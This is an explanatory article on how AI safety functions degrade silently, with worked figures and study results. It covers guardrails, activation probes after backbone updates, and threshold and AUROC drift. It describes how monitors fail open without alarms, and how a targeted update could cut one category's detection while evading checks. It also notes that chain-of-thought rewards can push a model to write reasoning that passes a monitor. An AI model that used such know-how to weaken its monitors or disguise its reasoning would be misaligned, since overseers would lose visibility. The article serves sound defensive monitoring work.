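# Silent Degradation of AI Safety Functions by Uncontrolled Inputs and Components

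## What a safety function is and how it can fail without a signal

A safety function is a part of a system whose task is to prevent or limit harm, such as the emergency stop on a factory robot or the filter that checks what people type into a chatbot. Many safety functions in AI systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. These components depend on data and models that other people maintain and sometimes change. Silent degradation occurs when such a change weakens the protection but causes no error, alarm or visible change in the routine figures. A chatbot filter that has degraded in this way still runs, responds as quickly as before and blocks some messages, but it blocks fewer of the harmful ones.

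The idea of a safety function comes from the engineering of hazardous plant and machinery, where it is central to the international standard IEC 61508. According to *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008), the standard assumes that risk never reaches zero and requires designers to add safety functions where the risk from a piece of equipment is too high. The value of a safety function is the risk it removes, which can't be measured by checking whether the function is running. Most of the trouble with silent degradation comes from making only that check and assuming that the risk has been reduced.

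### A chatbot with three safety functions

Suppose a company offers a chatbot to the public. Another organisation trains and updates the language model inside it, and the company runs that model on its own machines. Three safety functions protect the users and everyone else:

- A guardrail, a separate classifier, screens the messages going into the model and the answers coming out.
- An activation probe, a much smaller classifier, works on the internal states of the language model, the long lists of numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. The model whose states the probe uses is its backbone.
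- Trained refusals are the backbone's own tendency to decline harmful requests. The developer instilled it by training, and it resides in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

IEC 61508 separates the equipment under control from the systems that guard it, and in Ladkin's account the equipment never counts as a safety-related system. The guardrail fits this scheme well enough, but trained refusals do not fit it at all, because the same weights produce both the recipes and the refusals. Anyone who adjusts those weights to get better recipes is also working on a safety function, though they may not know it.

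All three contain learned components, which are hard to specify in the usual way. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training data specify what correct behaviour is. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples will get a response between theirs. The assumption is weakest under distribution shift, a difference between the data on which engineers built or tested a component and the data it now receives. The National Academies trace such shifts to training data that cover some operating conditions poorly, to training on simulations, and to a changed mix of cases. The last cause is easy to overlook because no single input needs to be new. A medical imaging system trained at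 a university hospital can make more errors at a veterans' hospital because conditions that were rare at the first are common at the second.

Engineers can accept a dependency on data if they control the data. An input or component is controlled when someone versions it, tests changes to it and announces them to whoever is responsible for the safety function. If any of these steps is missing, it is uncontrolled. This practice is long established in industry. HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, lists management of change among the good practices for instrumented systems in process plants, including control over who can access the software. Control is harder for the chatbot company, which cannot version what its users type. It may also let the model retrieve web pages that strangers edit, or install a new backbone because it writes better without telling the people who maintain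 the probe.

The company may also use another provider's guardrail. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that returns a "flagged" verdict and a score for each category of harm, which developers can use for logging, routing or human review. The company could set its own threshold on those scores, but the model that produces them changes. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* introduced a replacement that OpenAI described as more accurate, with newly calibrated scores. In a copy of the documentation on a third party's site, OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that custom policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". This leaves retesting and recalibration to the customer, and a customer that never reruns its tests has an uncontrolled component, however carefully the provider manages it.

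A simple coding mistake can also disable a guardrail run by an outside provider. OpenAI notes that when a developer requests an answer and its moderation scores in one call, the model "still generates normally", and the developer's application has to review the scores before it displays anything. If a programmer accidentally deletes that check, the service still returns accurate scores, but the application displays the answer regardless of them.

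### Thresholds, rates and the direction of a failure

Guardrails and probes usually produce a score for each item, with a higher score for a more suspicious one. The threshold is the score at or above which the detector flags the item. Two rates describe what happens at a given threshold *t*:

- true-positive rate = the share of harmful items with a score of at least *t*
- false-positive rate = the share of harmless items with a score of at least *t*

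Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100% but also a false-positive rate of 100%. The pair of rates at the threshold in use is the operating point, and it determines how much protection users get.

Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold, so it is useful for comparing detectors but less useful for checking whether a deployed one still works.

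The operating point can move in either direction. A safety function fails open when it becomes more permissive than its designers intended, and fails closed when it blocks more than they intended. The chatbot's guardrail fails closed if it starts to flag questions about kitchen knives. People notice this quickly because the blocked users complain. Failing open is harder to notice because a user who asks for something dangerous and gets it has no reason to report it.

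### Why the daily figures stay calm

Say the chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. The guardrail flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or 9,990. Its true-positive rate is 75%, so it flags 750 of the harmful ones. The dashboard shows 10,740 flags.

Now suppose the true-positive rate halves, to 37.5%. The guardrail still flags 9,990 harmless prompts a day, but only 375 harmful ones. Total flags on the dashboard fall by about 3.5%, to 10,365, while the number of harmful prompts that get through rises from 250 a day to 625.

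With *N* prompts a day and a harmful share *p*, the count is

flags = *N* × [*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate]

and when *p* is tiny the second term swamps the first. In the example, false alarms make up 93% of all flags on a good day. Even a guardrail that had stopped catching anything harmful would produce 9,990 flags, only 7% below normal. And a 3.5% dip has plenty of innocent explanations: 3.5% fewer prompts would do it, or a false-positive rate that slipped from 1% to about 0.96% with no loss of protection whatever.

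The drop of 375 flags is hidden because real traffic varies with weekends, school holidays and new customers. If traffic were perfectly steady, with the same mix of prompts every day, chance would move the count by only about 100 flags (one standard deviation), and the drop would stand out. The example also depends on harm being rare. If 10% of the prompts were harmful, the same halving would reduce the count from 84,000 to 46,500, and someone would surely ask why.

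The kind of change also matters. In an idealised detector, scores for harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves centred on 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives almost exactly the operating point above. The table compares two ways the scores could drop by one point while the threshold stays the same.

| State of the detector | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC | Flags per day |
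|---|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | about 10,740 |
| All scores one point lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | about 810 |
| Only the harmful prompts' scores one point lower | 1% | 37% | 0.921 | about 10,360 |

Both changes remove half the protection. If all the scores fall together, the flag count drops sharply, which is easy to notice, but a newly measured AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed. If only the harmful prompts' scores fall, for example because attackers have found a new phrasing, the AUROC falls but the flag count hardly changes. Monitoring only one of these numbers can therefore miss a failure. Measuring AUROC also requires recent examples that someone has labelled harmful or harmless, which a flag counter does not provide.

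Published test results do not fill this gap. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports the guardrail's quality as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which also summarizes performance over all thresholds. The tests used datasets available at the September 26, 2024 release, and OpenAI notes that they do not cover later datasets or models. A customer cannot use these results to determine what share of this week's harmful prompts scored above the customer's own threshold.

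### Failures that diagnostics reveal, and failures that they miss

Safety engineers distinguished safe failures from dangerous ones long before chatbots existed. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* describes safe failures as those that may cause a spurious trip, such as a plant shutting down for no reason, and dangerous failures as those that may prevent the safety system from operating when it is needed. Ladkin uses the example of a car, where an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance but brakes that do not work are a danger.

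Failing closed corresponds roughly to a safe failure and failing open to a dangerous one, but blocking can also do harm. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) points out that an unnecessary emergency stop on a clear motorway is a hazard.

What matters more here is whether anyone finds out. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group that promotes the standard, distinguishes diagnosed failures, which the system reveals automatically, from undiagnosed ones. HSE uses the word "undetected" for dangerous failures that the diagnostics do not reveal. Engineers express the split with a quantity called diagnostic coverage (DC), which the glossary of Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, defines as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic diagnostic tests detect. If λD is the rate of all dangerous failures, then

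- rate of detected dangerous failures = λD × DC
- rate of undetected dangerous failures = λD × (1 − DC)

With a coverage of 90%, one dangerous failure in ten goes unseen.

The chatbot's guardrail can fail in both ways. If it crashes, a well-written application can detect the failure at once and hold the answer back. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI content filtering* recommends checking that the filter's result contains no error object. But a guardrail whose true-positive rate has halved still returns a complete, well-formed result, with a low score and no error object. Uptime monitors have zero diagnostic coverage for this failure, however many are added.

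A failure can stay undetected for a long time. HSE explains that the probability of such a failure having occurred grows until something reveals it and someone repairs it, which is why plants test their safety systems periodically. With a small constant failure rate λ and a test every *T* hours, the average unavailability is λ*T*/2. The 61508 Association states that the accepted model covers random hardware failures at a constant rate. The distinction between revealed and undetected failure also applies to learned components, but the failure rates do not carry over. Valves corrode at different rates, whereas a probe can lose half its effect on every server at once when someone installs a new backbone.

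Diagnostics can fail too, and it is not obvious whether to classify such a failure as dangerous. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, a blog post from a chip maker, describes a machine with a single working channel and an external monitor. Losing the monitor could be classified as having no direct effect, because the machine keeps running as before. It could also be classified as dangerous, because later failures of the channel will go undetected, which lowers the probability that the safety function will work when required. The second classification suits the chatbot better. If someone disconnects the job that scores the guardrail against labelled examples, no user is immediately worse off, but the company loses its means of noticing when the guardrail later fails.

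Some experimental evidence indicates that failures without a signal are easy to produce in learned components. Yang and Wang use "silent failure" for a confident but wrong output with no crash, exception or error code. They ran a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator through 100 ordinary scenarios, where it was 99% reliable, and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. They required it to detect any pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 31 of the difficult runs, the detector did not meet this requirement and gave no internal indication of the failure. A separate monitor that checked the outputs against the requirement caught 29 of the 31. In the other two, the detector had classified the pedestrian with high confidence as a different object, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule for that.

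The researchers designed those scenarios to provoke failures, so the 31% figure is not an estimate for real roads. Their term is also narrower than silent degradation because it applies to individual outputs. Every detector misses some cases, and the chatbot's guardrail let 250 harmful prompts through on its best day. Silent degradation means that the rate of such misses has risen without anyone knowing.

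*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) places such failures in a wider class of failures that weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught other errors. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. Its description explains why a weakened guardrail is worse than an equally weakened spelling checker. The spelling checker's misses remain visible on the page, whereas a weakened guardrail flags fewer of the cases from which the company would have learned that something was wrong.

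### Changing anything changes everything

Functional safety engineering explains how a failure can stay hidden, but it is less useful for explaining why a part that nobody touched would stop working. People who maintained large machine-learning systems have explained this better. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe the maintenance burden that builds up when such systems grow quickly. Much of this "debt" involves data dependencies. A compiler or linker can detect that one program calls another, but there may be no tool that records which models take another system's output as input.

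An unstable data dependency is an input signal whose behaviour changes over time. The signal may come from another model that its owners update, or belong to a different team that can change it at any time. Even an improvement to the signal can do damage. Sculley and colleagues describe a signal that was miscalibrated when engineers trained a model on it. The model learned to fit the error, so a silent correction to the signal makes the model's output worse. Suppose the chatbot's guardrail uses a toxicity score from another team, the score is 0.2 too high for every text, and the guardrail's developers have therefore set the threshold at 0.7. If the other team corrects the score, the guardrail fails open, because a message that used to score 0.8 now scores 0.6 and passes.

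The counterpart is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues observe that engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is at hand unless access restrictions stop them. The chatbot's probe is arguably an extreme case, because it reads internal states that the backbone's developers never offered as an output or promised to keep stable. Those developers may not know that the probe exists, so they could hardly warn its owners about a change.

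Sculley and colleagues sum up the general difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its input signals together, so a change in the distribution of one input may change the importance or use of all the others. The same goes for adding or removing an input, selecting different training data, or changing nearly any setting. Shankar and Garcia (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, illustrate this with a small edit that changes the default value of a feature from 0 to −1. Suppose that a guardrail multiplies this feature by 2 and adds the result to its score. Every message for which the feature is missing now scores two points lower, and in the bell-curve example one point was enough to halve the number of messages caught.

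The rule covers two mechanisms. The first occurs when engineers retrain a model on changed data, which shifts all its weights, including those for inputs that did not change. The second occurs when they don't retrain the model, so it applies its old weights to input values those weights were not fitted to. A frozen guardrail or probe avoids the first but is still fully exposed to the second, so the fact that nobody has changed a filter is weak evidence that it works.

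In practice, the rule means that nobody can tell whether a change is harmless by looking at it, so somebody has to measure its effect. Taken literally, the rule is an exaggeration, because many changes have no measurable effect. Sculley and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to keep a frozen, versioned copy of a signal until someone has vetted the new one, though the copy may go stale. They also criticize passing scores around as bare numbers, which makes the problem worse. Someone who finds a value of 0.7 in a log can't tell from the number which model version produced it or whether it is a probability.

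All this rests more on professional experience than on measurement. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) classes the 2015 work as a conceptual essay without an empirical classification. Its review of 60 later studies distinguishes 31 types of such debt and links them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. This catalogue shows that the routes exist but gives no frequencies, and experiments on each route are needed to measure how much a safety function loses.

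### What can change

For the chatbot, and for machines with learned safety monitors, these are the main things that can move under a safety function that nobody has edited:

- the backbone, whose update alters the internal states on which engineers trained a probe;
- the text a filter reads, when retrieved documents, longer conversations or new groups of users bring in material unlike the test set;
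- the weights that hold the refusals, which developers alter when they train a model further for a new task or compress it to save memory;
- the training signal, if a mistake lets the reward depend on a model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts) and so gives the model an incentive to write reasoning that a monitor will pass;
- the sensors or the controller of a machine, where a replaced camera or a software update changes what a safety monitor receives or what its commands do.

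## Model updates beneath a fixed activation probe

Of the chatbot's three safety functions, the activation probe depends most closely on a component that someone else controls. A guardrail works on text, which looks much the same whichever model produced it, but the probe's input changes whenever the company installs a new backbone. If the new backbone has a different width, the probe receives input of the wrong length and the program crashes, so somebody has to fix it. If the width is the same, as with a fine-tuned copy and many new releases, the probe keeps returning scores and the application keeps comparing them with the old threshold.

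### What stays fixed and what moves

For every prompt, each layer of the backbone computes a hidden state, which in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe's developers choose one layer. They rescale each number by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a list *z*. The probe's score is

*s* = *w* · *z* + *b*

where *w* · *z* means multiplying each number in *z* by its own weight and adding up the products. Training on labelled prompts determines the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The developers then score a set of harmless prompts and choose the threshold *T* so that 1% of them reach it.

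The layer, the rescaling figures, the weights, the constant and the threshold all belong to the old backbone. After an update, the same prompt produces a different *z*. If the update moves the average hidden state of harmless prompts by *d*, in the rescaled units, then it moves their average score by

*w* · *d* = |*w*| × |*d*| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the movement and the probe's weights. A large movement at right angles to *w* leaves the average score where it was, and a much smaller one along *w* can carry many harmless prompts across the threshold.

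*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that even models of equal width can use different bases, so the same information sits in different combinations of numbers. A probe trained on one such model therefore can't simply be reused on another. An update usually starts from the old weights, so much of how the model represents information should survive, but only measurement can show whether enough survives for the probe and its threshold to keep working.

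### The effect of a half-point shift

The bell-curve detector from the previous section, with harmless scores centred on 0, harmful ones on 3 and a threshold of 2.326, shows how little movement it takes. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the starting values are

- false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.326) = 1%
- true-positive rate = Φ(3 − 2.326) = Φ(0.674) ≈ 75%
- AUROC = Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983

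The √2 enters because the AUROC compares two independent scores, and the difference between them has a variance of 2.

Now an update lowers every score by 0.5. The false-positive rate becomes 1 − Φ(2.826), or about 0.24%, and the true-positive rate becomes Φ(0.174), or about 57%. Of the 1,000 harmful prompts the chatbot receives each day, the probe now misses 431, up from 250. The AUROC is still 0.983 because the two curves are still 3 apart.

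An upward shift of the same size raises the false-positive rate to 3.4% and the true-positive rate to 88%. The probe catches more harmful prompts, but it also flags about 33,900 harmless ones a day, up from 9,990.

### Ranking after quantization and fine-tuning

The example assumes that an update moves every score equally. A real update can also mix the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which lowers the AUROC. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often that happens. Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then changed the models and scored the same test prompts with the old probes. The study covered four monitoring tasks, twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training runs for each probe. Some compressed models did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells.

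The updates fall into two groups, quantization and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Developers can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model. QLoRA trains an adapter on a model that is already quantized. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop.

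| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells with a big drop | Cells with AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 formats | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
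| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

In the bell-curve detector, a 0.05 drop in AUC, from 0.983 to 0.933, means that the gap between the curves has shrunk from 3 standard deviations to about 2.1. If the false-positive rate stays at 1%, the true-positive rate falls from 75% to about 42%, and a daily flag count would not show this loss.

Duan attributes the split to the fact that quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes from each input, which mostly preserves the internal states too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The contrast is large, appears in both models, and holds for any big-drop threshold between 0.03 and 0.07.

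The exact percentages for fine-tuning are less reliable. The merged and unmerged rows use the same adapters, as a control for the method of serving, so their agreement confirms only that merging makes no difference. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight adapters, four for each model. The other variation comes from layers and repeated training of the probe, and cells that share an adapter tend to fail together. Duan trained one safety adapter three times with different random seeds and found that the median change varied by at most 0.024, so the result is not due to one unusual training run. But eight adapters are weak evidence for a rate that applies to fine-tuning in general.

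The share of cells with a big drop varied widely by task. Across all updates, it was 57.1% for probes that detect personal information, 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for what Duan calls refusal-compliance, the distinction between truly unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Part of this spread comes from the choice of updates. One of the three LoRA adapters trained the model to rewrite text without personal information, so it changed what the personal-information probes measure. Yet an adapter trained for safer refusals left the refusal-compliance probes almost intact. An engineer therefore can't tell from an update's purpose which probe it will damage.

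The fine-tuned model's activations still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but along a direction that the old probe weights *w* no longer match. This mismatch explains most of the lost AUROC. In a sample of 42 cells, new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the loss.

Bakker and Louizos try to remove the probe's dependence on direction. They describe each prompt by the angles between its hidden state and those of a few hundred fixed reference prompts, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles. The angles stay the same if an update rotates all the hidden states together. After updates, these probes kept their AUROC better than ordinary probes did. They also worked on unrelated models, preserving on average at least 85% of the original margin over chance. They can still fail on a new model where a freshly trained ordinary probe would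 easily find the property. Even when the AUROC is preserved, the old threshold may no longer fit.

### The threshold after public releases

Duan recorded AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The recall figure assumes that the threshold is reset for the updated scores. Each test set has at most 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate means one or two prompts. The chatbot company cannot tell from either figure how its already deployed threshold will perform.

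Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how probes trained on one model perform on a newer one. They used 16 pairs of older and newer publicly released models with up to nine billion parameters, and tested two of the pairs on a second dataset, which gave 18 cells. For each cell, they trained probes on the older model's activations on 3,200 prompts, picked the layer that worked best, and set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied the probe, layer and threshold unchanged to the newer model. Because a threshold that passes 99% of 1,000 harmless prompts depends on only about ten high scores, they re-divided the harmless prompts between calibration and testing 1,000 times and averaged the results.

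A cell counted as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by at least half. Ten cells failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. In the examples below, "base" means a model before chat training and "instruct" means the version trained to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | True-positive rate | AUROC |
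|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
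| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both instruct | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate rose most in the first row, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is averaged over the 1,000 re-divisions, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two averages.) Probes at a neighbouring layer of the same model flagged 5.3% of XSTest, a set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, before the update and 48.0% after it. The last row shows the only cell that failed open, where the probe lost half its detections.

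Someone who looked only at the AUROC would miss these problems. No cell's AUROC moved by more than 0.0058 in either direction, and all 18 probes were still sound by Duan's criteria. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 is perhaps the most instructive case because it looks so harmless. Both are versions of the same base model, and a standard measure of similarity between their hidden states never fell below 0.993 on a scale up to 1, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

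Whether such failures go unnoticed depends on what the company monitors. At the chatbot's million prompts a day, the Mistral update in the first row would raise daily flags from about 10,500 to about 152,000, which nobody would overlook. The update that failed open would lower them from about 10,700 to about 900. A flag counter would show this too, but a company that had just installed a better model might mistake the drop for an improvement. Flag counts are less useful for detecting failures in Duan's fine-tuned models, which often lost some of the separation itself.

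Four of the ten cells that failed closed are borderline because the spread over the re-divisions includes a ratio of 2. At a looser target of 5%, only five cells failed closed, while the one that failed open still did. The problem also occurs with nonlinear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probes with small neural networks in nine of the cells, seven failed closed, compared with eight when using linear probes.

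The two studies disagree about how far the AUROC falls. Even on their own LoRA fine-tunes, Shire and Kim found a median change of about −0.009, against Duan's −0.037. Differences in how they built the probes may explain some of the gap. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, good and bad, and used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Shire and Kim chose the best layer and averaged over tokens. At other layers they found AUROC falls of up to 0.106, and with the last position one of their updates came close to a big drop. They also report that Bakker and Louizos, using Qwen models and short refusal fine-tunes, measured average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points for standard probes. A well-chosen layer therefore probably protects the ranking partly, but no experiment has yet separated its effect from those of the model, the data and the task.

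### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim account for most of the change in the false-positive rate with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores (the first two "moments" of the distribution). Call them μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. For a harmless prompt whose old score was *f*(*x*), the model predicts the new score

*f̃*(*x*) = μ₁ + (*f*(*x*) − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

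It then counts the share of predicted scores at or above the old threshold *T*. The formula shifts and stretches the old distribution and keeps its shape, including any long tail. Solving it for *f*(*x*) shows that a fixed threshold on the new scores is equivalent to a different threshold on the old ones:

*T*′ = μ₀ + (*T* − μ₁) × σ₀/σ₁

Suppose that an update raises the mean of the harmless scores from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. Then *T*′ = (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 1.52, which has the same effect on false positives as lowering the original threshold from 2.326 to 1.52. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 6.4%. The shift alone would have raised it to 3.4%, and the stretch alone to 2.6%. A small change in spread matters because the threshold is far out in the tail, where few harmless prompts score and the curve is steep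 relative to its height.

Before computing any evaluation scores for their second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in at least 80% of 63 cells, which here include several layers for each update. It did so in 90.5%. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the rate had hardly moved in most of those cells and any sensible formula would do well there. In the 22 cells where the rate did move, the model came within that factor in 17, and a version with a shift but no stretch did so in 9. In the first group, for which they made no prediction in advance, the corresponding figures were 103 and 32 out of 120.

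The model can explain a change only after the update, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from scoring the same prompts on the new backbone. It also covers only harmless prompts, so it does not describe the true-positive rate. Still, it suggests that in most cases the update has not changed the harmless scores in a complicated way. Shire and Kim use the same idea in a check that a company can run after an update, with stored harmless prompts and no new labels.

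Their controlled fine-tunes show where the shift comes from. They trained LoRA adapters for one Mistral model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, for 25, 100 and 400 steps. After 25 steps, the safety adapter had moved the average harmless hidden state by about 51, and the general adapter by about 29. Both movements were nearly at right angles to the probe's weights, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.0013. Multiplying each distance by its cosine gives the movement along the probe, about 2.1 for the safety adapter and −0.04 for the general one. That fits the change in the true-positive rate, which rose by 27 points with the safety adapter and 4 with the general one.

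Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, which would explain why so many base-to-instruct updates fail closed. In every series, the threshold was furthest off after 25 steps rather than after longer training, so a company can't assume that a brief fine-tune is safe. However, each series was a single training run.

An update can also damage a probe's detection of one category of harm and leave the others intact, which overall averages hide. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the scores of one chosen category while changing everything else as little as possible. For one of three categories, three of five attempts lowered the probe's true-positive rate by at least ten points without triggering an alarm from either an AUROC check or their own estimate of the false-positive rate. The attack requires control of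 the update itself, and they do not claim that anyone has it.

### Why the two phases can't be compared

Shire and Kim ran their 18 cells in two phases with very different results. In Phase 1, eight of nine cells failed closed. In Phase 2, two of nine failed closed and one failed open. It is tempting to conclude that turning a base model into a chat model breaks a probe and that later updates are mostly harmless. The design does not permit this, because several things changed between the phases at once:

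| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of update | From a base model, mostly to its instruct version | Mostly between chat-trained versions |
| Input | Raw prompt for both models | Each chat model's own template, with its markers and system text |
| Averaging | Over all tokens | Over the user's message only |
| Test data | Aegis 2.0, with two cells on WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix |
| Choice of updates | No surviving written rule | A rule fixed before any evaluation scores existed |

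Any of these could contribute to the difference. Instruct models in deployment rarely receive a raw prompt without their template, so Phase 1 may overstate the effect on a real chatbot. Those updates may also have been unusual, since there is no written rule for how they were selected.

Template changes also complicate Phase 2. In three of its updates, the text reaching the model changed along with the weights, for example because the newer release inserts a default system message. Both Phase 2 cells that failed closed are among these three. Of the six updates with an unchanged format, only the Mistral one that failed open moved outside the range between half and double, and that release also changed two settings for handling positions and long texts. The weights may therefore be only part of the cause, and a new template can be as much an uncontrolled input for the probe's owners as new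 weights.

The direction of failure may depend on which position the probe reads. When Shire and Kim repeated Phase 2 with the hidden state at the last position of the formatted prompt, no cell failed closed and three failed open. The repeat also used new layers and new training settings for the probes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. But it does rule out reading the main results as evidence that updates tend to make the probe err on the side of caution. Only one of the headline cells failed open, which is too few to estimate how common such failures are.

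Some independent evidence supports the idea that the first round of chat training causes most of the damage. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous submission, still under review, that followed two other model families through training with a threshold set for 5% false positives. It found smaller movements when the starting model was already chat-trained. In Phase 2, the four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 also stayed close to their original rates, with ratios between 0.78 and 1.06. Phase 2 is the closer match for the chatbot company, which would normally replace one chat model with another, and a third of the Phase 2 cells left the accepted range.

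### Simulated drift and the claim of "about 1°"

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report much more alarming figures in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a logistic regression, a linear probe, to recognize toxic comments from the final hidden state of a Qwen model, scaled to length one. They used 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than chance, at a "drift" of σ = 0.02, which they equate with a turn of about 1°. If a turn of 1° could do that, almost every model update would break a probe.

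The drift is simulated. Sahoo and colleagues did not update a model. They altered the stored hidden states of the test comments and passed them to the unchanged classifier, and their appendix defines three ways of doing so:

- Gaussian drift adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
- Directional drift adds one random vector of length σ, the same for every comment.
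- Rotation blends each state with a randomly rotated copy of itself, at an angle of σ × 90°.

In each case they then scale the result back to length one. The smaller model's states have 896 coordinates, so the Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02 has a typical length of

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

against a state of length 1. In so many dimensions random noise is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the angle is about arctan(0.60), or 31°. Directional drift gives arctan(0.02), or 1.1°, and the rotation gives 1.8°. The description "about 1°" therefore fits the directional variant and is roughly right for the rotation, but it understates the Gaussian variant by a factor of about 30. The same goes for the statement that the perturbation is 2% of the embedding's length, which for Gaussian noise should be 60%.

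The small angle doesn't support the claim for the directional variant either. Adding the same vector to every state adds the same amount to every score, apart from a slight effect of the rescaling, so the AUROC should barely move, as in the half-point example. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report values between roughly 0.46 and 0.52 for all three variants at the largest drift, which their printed equation does not explain. Someone could settle the matter by running their public code.

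They also offer a theoretical reason for the collapse. If the score is typically about 1 and the weight vector has length √896, the noise in the score has a variance of 896 × 0.02², or about 0.36. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 2.8, just below the 3 that they regard as the limit of reliability. But noise of that size would change the sign of a score of 1 in only about 5% of cases, far below the 50% expected from chance.

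A more likely explanation is the rescaling step before the classifier, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The typical standard deviation of a coordinate can't exceed 1/√896, or 0.033, in vectors of length one with 896 coordinates. Noise of 0.02 is therefore at least 60% as large as the variation the classifier learned from, and the ratio is higher if the states cluster together, so a collapse is not surprising.

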